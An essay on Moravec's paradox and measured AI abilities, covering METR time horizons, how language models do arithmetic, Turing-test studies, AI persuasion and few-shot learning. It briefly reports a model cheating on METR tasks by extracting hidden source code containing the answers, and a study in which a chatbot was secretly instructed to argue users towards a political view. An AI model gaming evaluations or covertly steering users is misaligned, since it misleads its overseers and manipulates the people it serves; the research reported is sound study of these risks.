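As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation has over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them it pays skilled professionals to do the work, and it averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which can be written as

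chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b).

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50 per cent time horizon is h, because the chance of success is one half when t equals h. If b is 1, the agent has an 80 per cent chance at tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and a 20 per cent chance at tasks four times as long. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

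Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the horizon grew from about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The margin of error for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its existing tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

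Small details of method now greatly affect estimates of models' time horizons. In March METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In June METR (2026) found that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored runs in which the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

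The exact horizon matters less for the paradox than how success rates change with task length. In software, at least, agents fail more often on tasks that take people longer. They do worse on the eight-hour tasks than on the eight-minute ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if whatever is hard for people were easy for machines.

The time a task takes people is still only a rough guide to whether a model can do it. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, which means it should have succeeded about half the time on tasks of roughly that length. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something besides length therefore affected which tasks it could do.

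Narayanan's question about sampling also applies here. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it acknowledged that this slightly changed what it was estimating. Its tasks are mostly self-contained, with results that a program can score. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

The difference may be large even within one industry. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated METR-style time horizons from models' general benchmark scores and compared them with figures from OpenAI and Google on work inside those companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

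METR has begun to test less tidy work. In November it published an updated evaluation with much longer tasks and some that call for judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026; described in Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing a good test is hard for people too, so it belongs in the cell for tasks that are hard for both, one of the two cells that the famous examples leave out.

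### Why 19,000 scored tasks are not a test

*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) covered far more of the economy than any of these studies, using about 19,000 task descriptions from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Schaal turned Erdil's account into four questions about each task: how much people differ in how well they do it, how much data there is, how much tacit knowledge it needs, and whether the brain has better methods for it than a neural network.

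Three language models answered each question with a score from 0 to 2. Schaal averaged the scores with equal weight and counted a task twice if it was central to its occupation. Management, science and technical jobs came out as the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction jobs as the least.

The result supports Erdil's theory less than its similarity to his predicted order suggests, because no machine attempted any of the 19,000 tasks. The models only judged whether each task had the features that the theory treats as important, so a similar order was likely from the start. Schaal also acknowledges that the instructions may have steered the models by giving debugging software as an example of a task with abundant data.

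The index correlates at 0.72 with one that Eloundou and colleagues built in 2024, but they too had a language model rate O*NET tasks, alongside human raters. Agreement between raters is evidence that they apply similar standards, but it can't show that those standards identify which tasks are hard for machines. Pharmacy technicians appear among the five most exposed occupations largely because one of the three models rated almost any job with "technician" in its name highly.

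A proper test would give machines a random sample of the tasks and compare their failures with Schaal's marks. The marks date from 2025, so they are at least a prediction that later results can contradict.

### Two forecasts, checked in late 2026

Erdil made his own predictions in December 2024, early enough to score. His list of early candidates included mathematics, software engineering and AI research.

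He was right about mathematics. Wang and colleagues point to recent AI breakthroughs on long-standing open problems and judge the latest systems comparable to highly skilled human researchers. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, the research group Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematical part of its index, which combines many benchmarks. On the software part, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167.

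Software has also progressed as Erdil expected, and faster than some specialists expected. In January 2026, Cotra's central forecast was a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative.

AI research has been partly automated. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explains most of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. But when METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, it thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

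These successes are weak evidence against Narayanan's claim that the paradox can't predict anything. Software time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, so anyone who extended the trend would have put software on the list. Automatic scoring would also explain the rapid progress in both mathematics and software.

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan wrote that AI reasoning good enough to replace human experts in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research was "still very much unsolved", and he called superhuman AI reasoning a myth. The first judgement has held up fairly well. METR's staff found no use for the tests that models designed, and none of the six models in Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

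The second is much harder to defend now that AI has made breakthroughs on long-standing open problems in mathematics. Narayanan would probably reply that mathematics is a closed domain. That is true of checking a proof, but the rules of logic don't determine which of countless possible approaches to try. His distinction between closed and open domains is still useful if it refers to how quickly and reliably a machine can detect its own mistakes.

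Erdil thinks brains and artificial networks work on basically similar principles, so the same tasks should tend to be hard for both, but that natural selection obscures this by favoring some abilities over others. Test results from 2026 mostly support this view. Harder questions, longer programming tasks and longer office work tend to be harder for both people and machines. Among the exceptions, machines fall furthest behind people on tasks that depend on space or timing, such as mental rotation, mazes and moving pop-ups, and are furthest ahead in calculation and vocabulary.

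All these tests took place on a screen, so they don't test Moravec's claim about physical skills. For on-screen tasks, how hard people find something is a fair guide to which of two mazes, or which of two programming tasks, will be harder for a machine, but a poor guide to whether the machine will be better at mazes or at arithmetic.

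## Why can a fluent language model find long multiplication hard?

The processor that runs a language model does billions of multiplications for every word fragment the model produces, but it is multiplying the network's weights by the numbers passing through it, not the numbers in the user's question. The user's "347 × 289" arrives as a few fragments of text, and the network can answer only if training has given it weights that turn those fragments into the right digits. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) points out that nobody equipped its model Claude with methods for arithmetic. Claude learned whatever methods it has from text.

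A model needs a general method for long multiplication because there are too many possible problems for memorising answers to be of much use. There are 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers and 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers.

### 347 × 289, column by column

The school method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which makes nine small products here. It then adds up the products that belong in the same column. If a₀ and b₀ are the units digits, a₁ and b₁ the tens digits, and so on, then the total for column k is the sum of every product aᵢ × bⱼ for which i + j = k, plus the carry from the column before. The last digit of that total goes into the answer and the rest carries over to the next column.

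| Column | Digit products | Carry in | Running sum | Write | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7×9 = 63 | 0 | 63 | 3 | 6 |
| Tens | 7×8 + 4×9 = 92 | 6 | 98 | 8 | 9 |
| Hundreds | 7×2 + 4×8 + 3×9 = 73 | 9 | 82 | 2 | 8 |
| Thousands | 4×2 + 3×8 = 32 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| Ten thousands | 3×2 = 6 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The final carry becomes the leading digit, so the answer is 100,283.

A person with a pencil works from right to left and only has to remember one carry at a time. A language model normally writes from left to right, so if it gives only the answer, it has to start with the digit that the school method produces last. That digit can depend on everything to its right. For example, 347 × 289 is 100,283, but 347 × 288 is 99,936, so lowering one factor by one changes the leading digit from 1 to 9. The model also has a fixed amount of computation for each fragment of the answer,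 because it produces each one in a single pass through the same number of layers, however long the numbers are.

### How models add 36 and 59

Researchers have a fairly detailed picture of how models solve a simpler problem, adding two-digit numbers. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using "features", units that often respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6. They then traced how the features influenced one another as the model completed "36+59=".

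Researchers found that the model added 36 and 59 by two main routes in parallel. One estimated the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which makes about 92. The other worked out only the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 makes a number ending in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

To test this, the researchers reversed particular features and checked how the answer changed. When they suppressed the feature for the final 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing the feature for the final 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 expected by the same logic, so they warn against reading too much into the exact digits. There is better evidence that the routes are separate, because interfering with the last-digit features left the rough-size features mostly intact, and vice versa.

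The model uses the same parts in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found the feature for 6 + 9 active when the model had to predict the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Yet when they asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the one. These are favourable cases, since the researchers' method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

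In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) first examined how models store numbers. They looked at the internal values that three open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters produced for the numbers from 0 to 99. The values formed a helix, which combines a line that tracks size with circles of 2, 5, 10 and 100 positions.

Adding then works like turning the hand of a clock. On the circle of ten, 36 sits six-tenths of the way round, in the same place as 6 and 16, and 59 sits nine-tenths of the way round. Adding them gives one and a half turns, which ends at 5. On the circle of 100, adding them gives 0.95 of a turn, which ends at 95.

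To test whether the model uses this pattern, Kantamneni and Tegmark saved its internal values for the first number in one sum, then ran a sum with a different first number and replaced that number's values with a nine-number helix description of the saved ones. This moved the output towards the first sum's answer, with about 86 per cent of the effect of restoring the saved values in full. A general-purpose summary of the same size had about 73 per cent of the effect. Deleting the helix hurt performance roughly as much as deleting everything the model had stored about the number. But for multiplying by 1.5, the general-purpose summary worked better than the helix, so models probably use some other structure for that.

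### Why the middle digits go wrong

The rough size and last digit of a two-digit sum are enough to determine it. For a product such as 100,283, they leave most of the middle digits undetermined, and small models make the mistakes one would expect. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small open models on 16,991 multiplications without tools or written steps. The wrong answers from one model, Qwen3.5-2B, were off by only 1.1 per cent on average, and it was less accurate on problems with more carries.

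When that model got the tens digit wrong, the digit it wrote was still correctly odd or even 92.7 per cent of the time, against about 44 per cent by chance. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model represents whether a digit is odd or even more reliably than it represents the exact digit, which would fit a circle with two positions. Models from Meta and Google showed no such effect, possibly because they were too inaccurate for any pattern to appear.

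In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers. The network wrote the units digit first, as people do on paper. It still got less than 1 per cent of the products right, although about 81 per cent of its individual digits were correct. It quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the third-lowest, but never the four remaining middle digits. A network with twelve layers instead of two did no better. An earlier model with two billion parameters did reach 95 per cent before it stopped improving, so size has some effect.

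Long multiplication is hard to learn because training improves a network only by small steps. Small steps are enough to learn the outer digits of the answer. To get the middle digits, the network must retrieve many digit products and add them together, and a partly learned version of that method is little use. Training settled into a state that no small change would improve.

Bai and colleagues found two ways to train a network to do long multiplication. In the first, the training examples initially included the working, such as 48 + 360 = 408 for 12 × 34, and the researchers deleted a little more of it in each round until only the question and answer remained. The network then multiplied with 100 per cent accuracy and no written steps. It had learned to store digit products at earlier positions in the text and retrieve them later. In the second, the researchers trained the network without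 any working to predict the running sum for each column (the fourth column of the table above) as well as the answer, and it reached 99 per cent accuracy.

Even a two-layer network could represent a working method for multiplication, but ordinary training had failed to find it. Training the network to predict running sums is a narrow fix, because someone who already understood multiplication had to choose that target, and for many tasks nobody knows an equivalent one.

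### Writing out the steps

A simpler remedy is to let the model show its working. To multiply 347 by 289, it can write 347 × 9 = 3,123, 347 × 80 = 27,760 and 347 × 200 = 69,400, then add the results. Everything it writes becomes part of its input, so the text serves as its memory. The model also makes another pass through its layers for each fragment it writes, so longer problems get more computation. In a very small trial in *Large Language Models* (2026), a model solved one of three products on its own and all three when its input included a worked example.

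Even when a model writes out its working, each step still has to be small enough for it to get right. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a model with about 10.6 million parameters that got single-digit products right and could add two numbers almost perfectly. It scored zero on multi-digit multiplication, where the format it had learned required it to add as many as nine numbers at once.

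Models can also make mistakes on steps well within their ability. In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), Qwen3-8B tried to multiply 62 by 79. It correctly wrote the partial products, 558 and 4,340, but gave their sum as 4,858 instead of 4,898.

Rare errors add up over a long calculation. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, use a simple model in which each operation goes wrong independently with probability p, so the chance of completing N operations without error is (1 − p)^N. With an error rate of 1 per cent, a calculation of 20 operations comes out right 82 per cent of the time, and one of 300 only 5 per cent. In their tests of several companies' models, accuracy fell steeply as the numbers gained digits, often to nearly zero for problems harder than multiplying two five-digit numbers. The models could read the numbers correctly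 more than 99 per cent of the time, so misreading was not the main cause.

### Handing the sum to a calculator

The other remedy is to have the model pass the numbers to ordinary software. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google in *AI-rithmetic*, using addition, which is easier than multiplication. They asked models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. As the numbers grew, every model without a code tool, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, fell well short of perfect accuracy.

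Most of the models' errors were familiar from school arithmetic. The models lined up the two numbers incorrectly, or they made carrying mistakes, carrying a one when a column came to 9 and failing to carry when it came to 10. These two kinds of error accounted for 63 per cent of GPT-5's mistakes and 92 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it usually wrote a short program to do the calculation, and it did far better. It still made occasional mistakes, either because it didn't use the tool or because it copied the result wrongly. A calculator removes the need to carry digits, but the model still has to recognise when it needs one, enter the right numbers and report the result correctly.

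### What models could do by mid-2026

The best models had largely overcome the problem at moderate lengths, even without writing out steps. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) had models answer four-digit multiplications immediately. GPT-5.5 got 98.5 per cent right, while the earlier GPT-5.2 got 33.2 per cent. The researchers caution that their figures aren't a ranking, because they couldn't control how each company ran its models. But a gap that large makes it hard to argue that language models are inherently unable to multiply without written steps.

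The most recent evidence on models that are free to write out their working is *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal check updated in June 2026. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each answered all 35 questions correctly, including five attempts at multiplying two nine-digit numbers. The write-up doesn't say whether the models could use tools, so some may have had a calculator.

### Easy for which machine?

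A language model can perform billions of operations on 347 × 289 and still get it wrong, although the school method takes only a couple of dozen elementary steps. The problem is very easy by Moravec's standard, which rates a task by how little computation it needs. But the amount of computation a task needs is a poor guide to its difficulty unless the machine is organised to do that kind of computation.

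In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) trained a network with just 321 parameters to multiply binary numbers. Wei laid out the two numbers as a grid, with a cell for each digit product, and the network learned to update each cell from its immediate neighbours. Products move diagonally into a single column and carries pass from one cell to the next, until nothing changes. The network trained on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, yet it made no errors in tests with numbers of up to 4,096 bits, or more than 1,200 decimal digits. Transformers that used the same grid learned the single update perfectly but failed when they had to apply it repeatedly on larger grids.

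Wei concludes that multiplication was never as hard as people thought. That is fair up to a point, but much of the method was built into the design before the network learned anything. The grid contains all the digit products from the start, and a conventional program supplied the correct next state during training.

Ordinary software can also get long multiplication wrong. The first version of *LLM Mental Math* marked its hardest question against a wrong answer because the programming language JavaScript had rounded the product. The correct product has 18 digits, which the IBM 650 would have calculated exactly in 1954, but JavaScript's standard numbers are reliable to only about 16.

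A claim that a task is easy for machines therefore has to specify the machine and what help it has. Arithmetic was the easiest kind of puzzle for every model in the puzzle study by Wang and colleagues, but the numbers were small and the models could reason at length before answering. Comparisons with people should also use similar conditions, so a model that must answer at once should be compared with a person who has no pencil.

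## Has conversation been automated?

Language models can now pass for people in short written chats with strangers. AI researchers had expected machines to master conversation late because it seemed to need nearly everything a person knows, whereas long multiplication needs only a few rules and a reliable memory. There is less evidence on speech and on long acquaintance, and it is less favourable to the machines.

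### Why conversation seemed to need everything else

In "Joe took the milk out of the fridge because it had gone off", the word "it" refers to the milk. If the sentence ends "because it had broken down", "it" refers to the fridge. The grammar is the same both times, so the listener has to know that milk spoils and fridges break down.

Listeners also need to know about the speaker. Suppose Ann asks whether the chemist is open and Ben replies, "It's Sunday." Taken literally, his reply doesn't answer her question. Ann has to assume that Ben means to help, that he knows the chemist shuts on Sundays, and that he expects her to know it too.

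The facts a listener might need have no obvious limit, and early programmers had to enter them by hand. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT between 1968 and 1970, avoided this problem by covering only a set of simulated blocks, which it could discuss and rearrange.

Researchers came to call problems like this "AI-complete", meaning that a machine could solve one only if it had human-level general intelligence. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with "NP-complete" problems in computer science, but the analogy is loose. Mathematicians have proved that a fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all the others, whereas nobody has shown how to turn a machine that can chat into one that can fold shirts. Calling a problem AI-complete was therefore a guess that certain abilities could not be achieved separately.

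### Turing's game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss, and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as before. In the usual modern version, a machine and a person both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

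Turing wanted his test to separate people's intellectual abilities from their physical ones, so the players can't see, touch or hear one another. It therefore leaves out most of what Moravec later found hard to automate.

One of Turing's sample questions is to add 34,957 and 70,764. The sample answer, given after about 30 seconds, is 105,621, which is too low by 100. A machine that immediately gave the correct answer would have revealed that it was a machine.

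Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a forecast, not the pass mark. It also describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. Players identified their partner correctly in 68 per cent of all games, and in 60 per cent of games when the partner was a model. Those figures fall within Turing's forecast, but players had only one partner at a time, so they had no human to compare the machine with.

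### The three-party tests

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) restored the comparison. Interrogators chatted on a split screen with a person and a machine at the same time, then chose which was human. The players were 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They played 1,023 games of up to five minutes, and the typical game contained only eight messages. The machines replied after a short delay.

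The researchers told every language model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. They also gave it the rules and some recent news. Some models were also given the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules. In a later experiment, 205 people from Prolific played 15-minute games.

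The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

| Machine | Students, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | – |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26 | 47 | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | – |
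| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 17 |

Interrogators who were guessing would pick the machine as the human half the time, so Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if its score was not significantly below 50 per cent. Every model with a persona passed, and interrogators chose GPT-4.5 significantly more often than the real person. Without a persona, GPT-4.5 and Llama clearly failed with the students, but their scores on Prolific were too close to 50 per cent to tell whether they had failed.

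In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models could behave like people but were less able to work out what that required. A newer model has since done both. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) described their experiment to ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it to write the prompt. The prompt it wrote called for small hesitations, forgotten details and light sarcasm, and ruled out lists and constant friendly validation.

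The researchers then ran the test in Finnish and expected the model to fail. Models have far less Finnish than English to learn from, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. In earlier versions of the game, even second-generation Finnish Somalis found it hard to pass as members of the majority. But of 36 judges, 17 correctly identified the human, 16 mistook the model for the human and 3 were undecided.

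There were too few judges for that result alone to rule out that Finns would be right about two-thirds of the time. But the judges did no better on individual questions, with 66 right answers, 70 wrong and 42 undecided. The software did help the model by instructing it to match the length of the human's answer.

### What a pass measures

Both experiments suggest that interrogators compare each player with their own idea of how people and machines talk. Sixteen of the Finnish judges relied on colloquial language as a sign of a human in 23 assessments. They were right twice and wrong 15 times, although language is usually the judges' most reliable clue when the impostor is a person. In San Diego, some interrogators picked ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude.

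This explains how a machine can seem more human than a human, since it only has to fit the interrogator's expectations better. It also means that pass rates could fall as people learn how models write. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games, while 61 per cent included small talk, although Turing had hoped for questions about almost any field of human endeavour.

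A Turing test measures whether a machine can pass for a human, but people usually talk for other reasons, such as to settle a bill or cheer up a friend, and the test doesn't measure whether a machine can do those things. This is a better objection to the test as a measure of automation than an old one associated with the philosopher John Searle, that a machine could imitate conversation without understanding it. Searle's objection matters for whether machines think, but automation only requires the same results.

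The passes count against the idea that conversation is AI-complete, at least for short chats. GPT-5 passed the 15-minute test, yet the newer GPT 5.3 still performed at chance on the mental rotation problems that Tan and colleagues gave to children. Someone who believes conversation is AI-complete could reply that small talk with a stranger doesn't test the hard parts of it.

### Taking turns in speech

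Typed conversation leaves out timing, one of the most demanding parts of spoken conversation. People usually begin to answer about a fifth of a second after the other person stops speaking. Preparing even a single word takes longer than that, so listeners must plan their reply while the other person is still talking and predict when the speaker will finish.

Traditional voice assistants waited for a silence, turned the speech into text, composed a reply and then read it out. Each step added delay, and the assistants could treat a pause for thought as the end of a turn. Newer models can listen and speak at once because they process both sides of the conversation as continuous sound. Moshi, which the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, could begin a reply in about a fifth of a second. Speed is therefore no longer the obstacle, but a machine still has to judge whether the other person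 has finished speaking.

*Human or Machine?* (2026) reports a Turing test for speech in which judges rated machines as human much less often than real people. In English, they rated 86.7 per cent of human speakers' responses as human, but no more than 37.8 per cent of any machine's. In Chinese, the figures were 70.0 and 36.6 per cent.

Newer models have replaced GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, two of the systems tested, so the gap may have narrowed. The scores also do not separate the effect of timing from that of voice or wording. GPT-4o scored 25.9 per cent in English, but it had also done badly in the typed test without a persona, so what it said may have given it away as much as how it sounded.

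### Repair, common ground and long acquaintance

People often misunderstand each other in conversation and correct the mistake as they talk, by asking "who?" or saying "no, the other Anna". This builds common ground, which is what they both know and know that the other knows.

The Turing tests offer only indirect evidence on repair. Jones and Bergen's interrogators were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried a standard trick for overriding a model's instructions. A person who receives gibberish will probably ask what it means, so an interrogator may recognize a model that responds differently. But few interrogators used either approach, and those who did may have been better judges anyway.

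The students could draw on common ground by asking each other about campus slang and places to eat, and they were better than the Prolific players at spotting machines. Even so, when GPT-4.5 had a persona, they usually picked it as the human over a fellow student. The researchers had included the current psychology courses in its instructions, so it started with some of the knowledge students pick up on campus.

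Conversation over weeks also requires memory. A language model's weights don't normally change while it chats, so any information from last week has to be text that software puts back into its input. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) used such text when they moved people to a new chatbot. They asked participants who already used AI to have their usual model write a handover document about them, which the new chatbot could draw on. Over the first four weeks, participants' average trust in the new chatbot rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

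Rising trust suggests that people found the chatbot tolerable to talk to, but not that it stayed consistent. The longest of the Finnish games lasted 100 minutes. Judges relied on whether answers were consistent with each other in only 9 of 178 assessments, and in those they did no better than chance. Jones and Bergen suggest tests of an hour or several hours. To test consistency over weeks, judges would have to keep returning to earlier conversations to look for contradictions.

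### Changing someone's mind

Persuasion is a harder test than imitation because success depends on what the other person does or believes afterwards. Models can also be compared directly with people who are unusually good at it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared frontier models with several groups of human persuaders across 18,978 typed conversations.

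In the main experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change with that of a control group who chatted about something unrelated to politics. Ordinary people moved opinion by 4.7 points and professional canvassers by 6.9. The strongest human group was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours on average and could win cash prizes. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more than they did.

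Forty-three of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but they still lost. They had taken about 95 seconds to write 54-word replies, while the AI had produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters.

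The models' advantage therefore seems to come from how much they can say in the time available. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Groups that made more claims were more persuasive, whether the persuaders were people or machines, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Still, the models tied with coached debaters even without a speed advantage, which is remarkable and hard to explain as a stylistic trick.

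The models were also better at raising money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with those who had chatted about something else, participants who had talked to canvassers from a professional fundraising firm gave about 7 pence more, and those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more.

Most of the effect on opinion wore off. Among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. All these conversations were typed and took place between strangers, so friends or skilled speakers might do better in person than the debaters did.

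Participants in these experiments had also agreed to discuss a set topic. Velez and colleagues examined what happens without such an agreement. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot for everyday purposes. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

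The open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points in the intended direction. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, which could easily have been chance. A more sensitive three-question scale did detect a small effect from the covert argument, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

Part of the reason is that the chatbot seldom had a chance to persuade. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject. But allowing for this only doubled the estimated effect. When the chatbot did raise the policy, it typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

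The result shows that skill in an arranged conversation is a poor guide to influence in an ordinary one, where the other person chooses the subject. It doesn't show that machines are worse than people at the covert task, because no person attempted it. A friend who kept steering a conversation about holidays towards basic income might do no better.

### Why language fell before manual skill

The data explanation of Moravec's paradox easily accounts for this order, because people have recorded far more language than movement. They have written at length even about being in love or feeling the wind on their face, and Jones and Bergen found that questions about such experiences were among the least useful for identifying a machine.

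The Finnish test complicates this explanation slightly, because Segersven and Henttonen expected the shortage of Finnish text to matter and found no sign that it did. Perhaps a model needs only a moderate amount of text in one language once it has learned a great deal from others. Robots have no comparable collection of recorded movement to learn from.

Erdil's evolutionary account gives the same order, but he published it when models were already fluent, so their fluency doesn't confirm a prediction. A fairer test would compare how well models handle different parts of conversation. Animals called to each other long before anyone used words, so his account implies that tone and timing should be harder to automate than wording. Spoken systems' poor scores fit this prediction, but they also fit the data explanation if developers have had far more text than recorded conversation to train on.

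Sceptics say that models still lack two things that human speakers have, the first being a purpose of their own. In all these experiments people chose the machine's goal, whether that was seeming human or raising money for a charity. A model that wins an argument on instruction has automated the arguing but not the decision that the argument was worth having.

The other is experience of what they are talking about. The evidence for this is mixed. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier Turing test among rock climbers in which the model knew the slang and the facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. In San Diego, questions about human experience hardly helped. The judges may explain the difference, since climbers know what fear on a rock face is like and can ask about details that people seldom write down. The Finnish judges, who shared no such speciality,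 did slightly better than chance when they relied on signs of a personal life, such as memories, tastes and routines.

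## Can machines learn from a few examples as people do?

People use the word "learning" for three separate abilities: grasping a new concept, adapting within a session and retaining the result for months. Someone playing an unfamiliar card game grasps what a trump is within a hand or two, gives up tactics that keep losing as the evening goes on, and still knows how to play six months later. Machines have made very different progress on these three abilities.

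The best language models can now learn many new rules from a few examples, and can work out an unfamiliar puzzle game in fewer moves than a typical person. They retain what they worked out only if software saves it as text and puts it back into their input. They also needed far more data than any child receives before they could learn quickly.

### A letter seen once

In 2015 people still had a clear advantage over machines in few-shot learning, which means learning a new concept or task from a handful of examples. *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) studied this with Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. In the main test, people saw one drawing of an unfamiliar character and had to find the same character among 20 that someone else had drawn. They chose wrongly 4.5 per cent of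 the time, compared with 13.5 per cent for a standard neural network for images and 8.0 per cent for one designed to compare pairs of images.

The researchers' own program, which used a method they called Bayesian program learning, was wrong only 3.3 per cent of the time. It treated a character as a recipe for drawing, with a number of strokes, a shape for each stroke, and a rule for where each one starts. Given a drawing, it searched for the recipes most likely to have produced it:

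P(recipe | drawing) ∝ P(drawing | recipe) × P(recipe).

The last factor is the probability of the recipe before the program processes the drawing. This probability is higher for recipes with common strokes and arrangements, which the program had learned from 30 other alphabets. One example was enough because the program had already learned these patterns in how people write.

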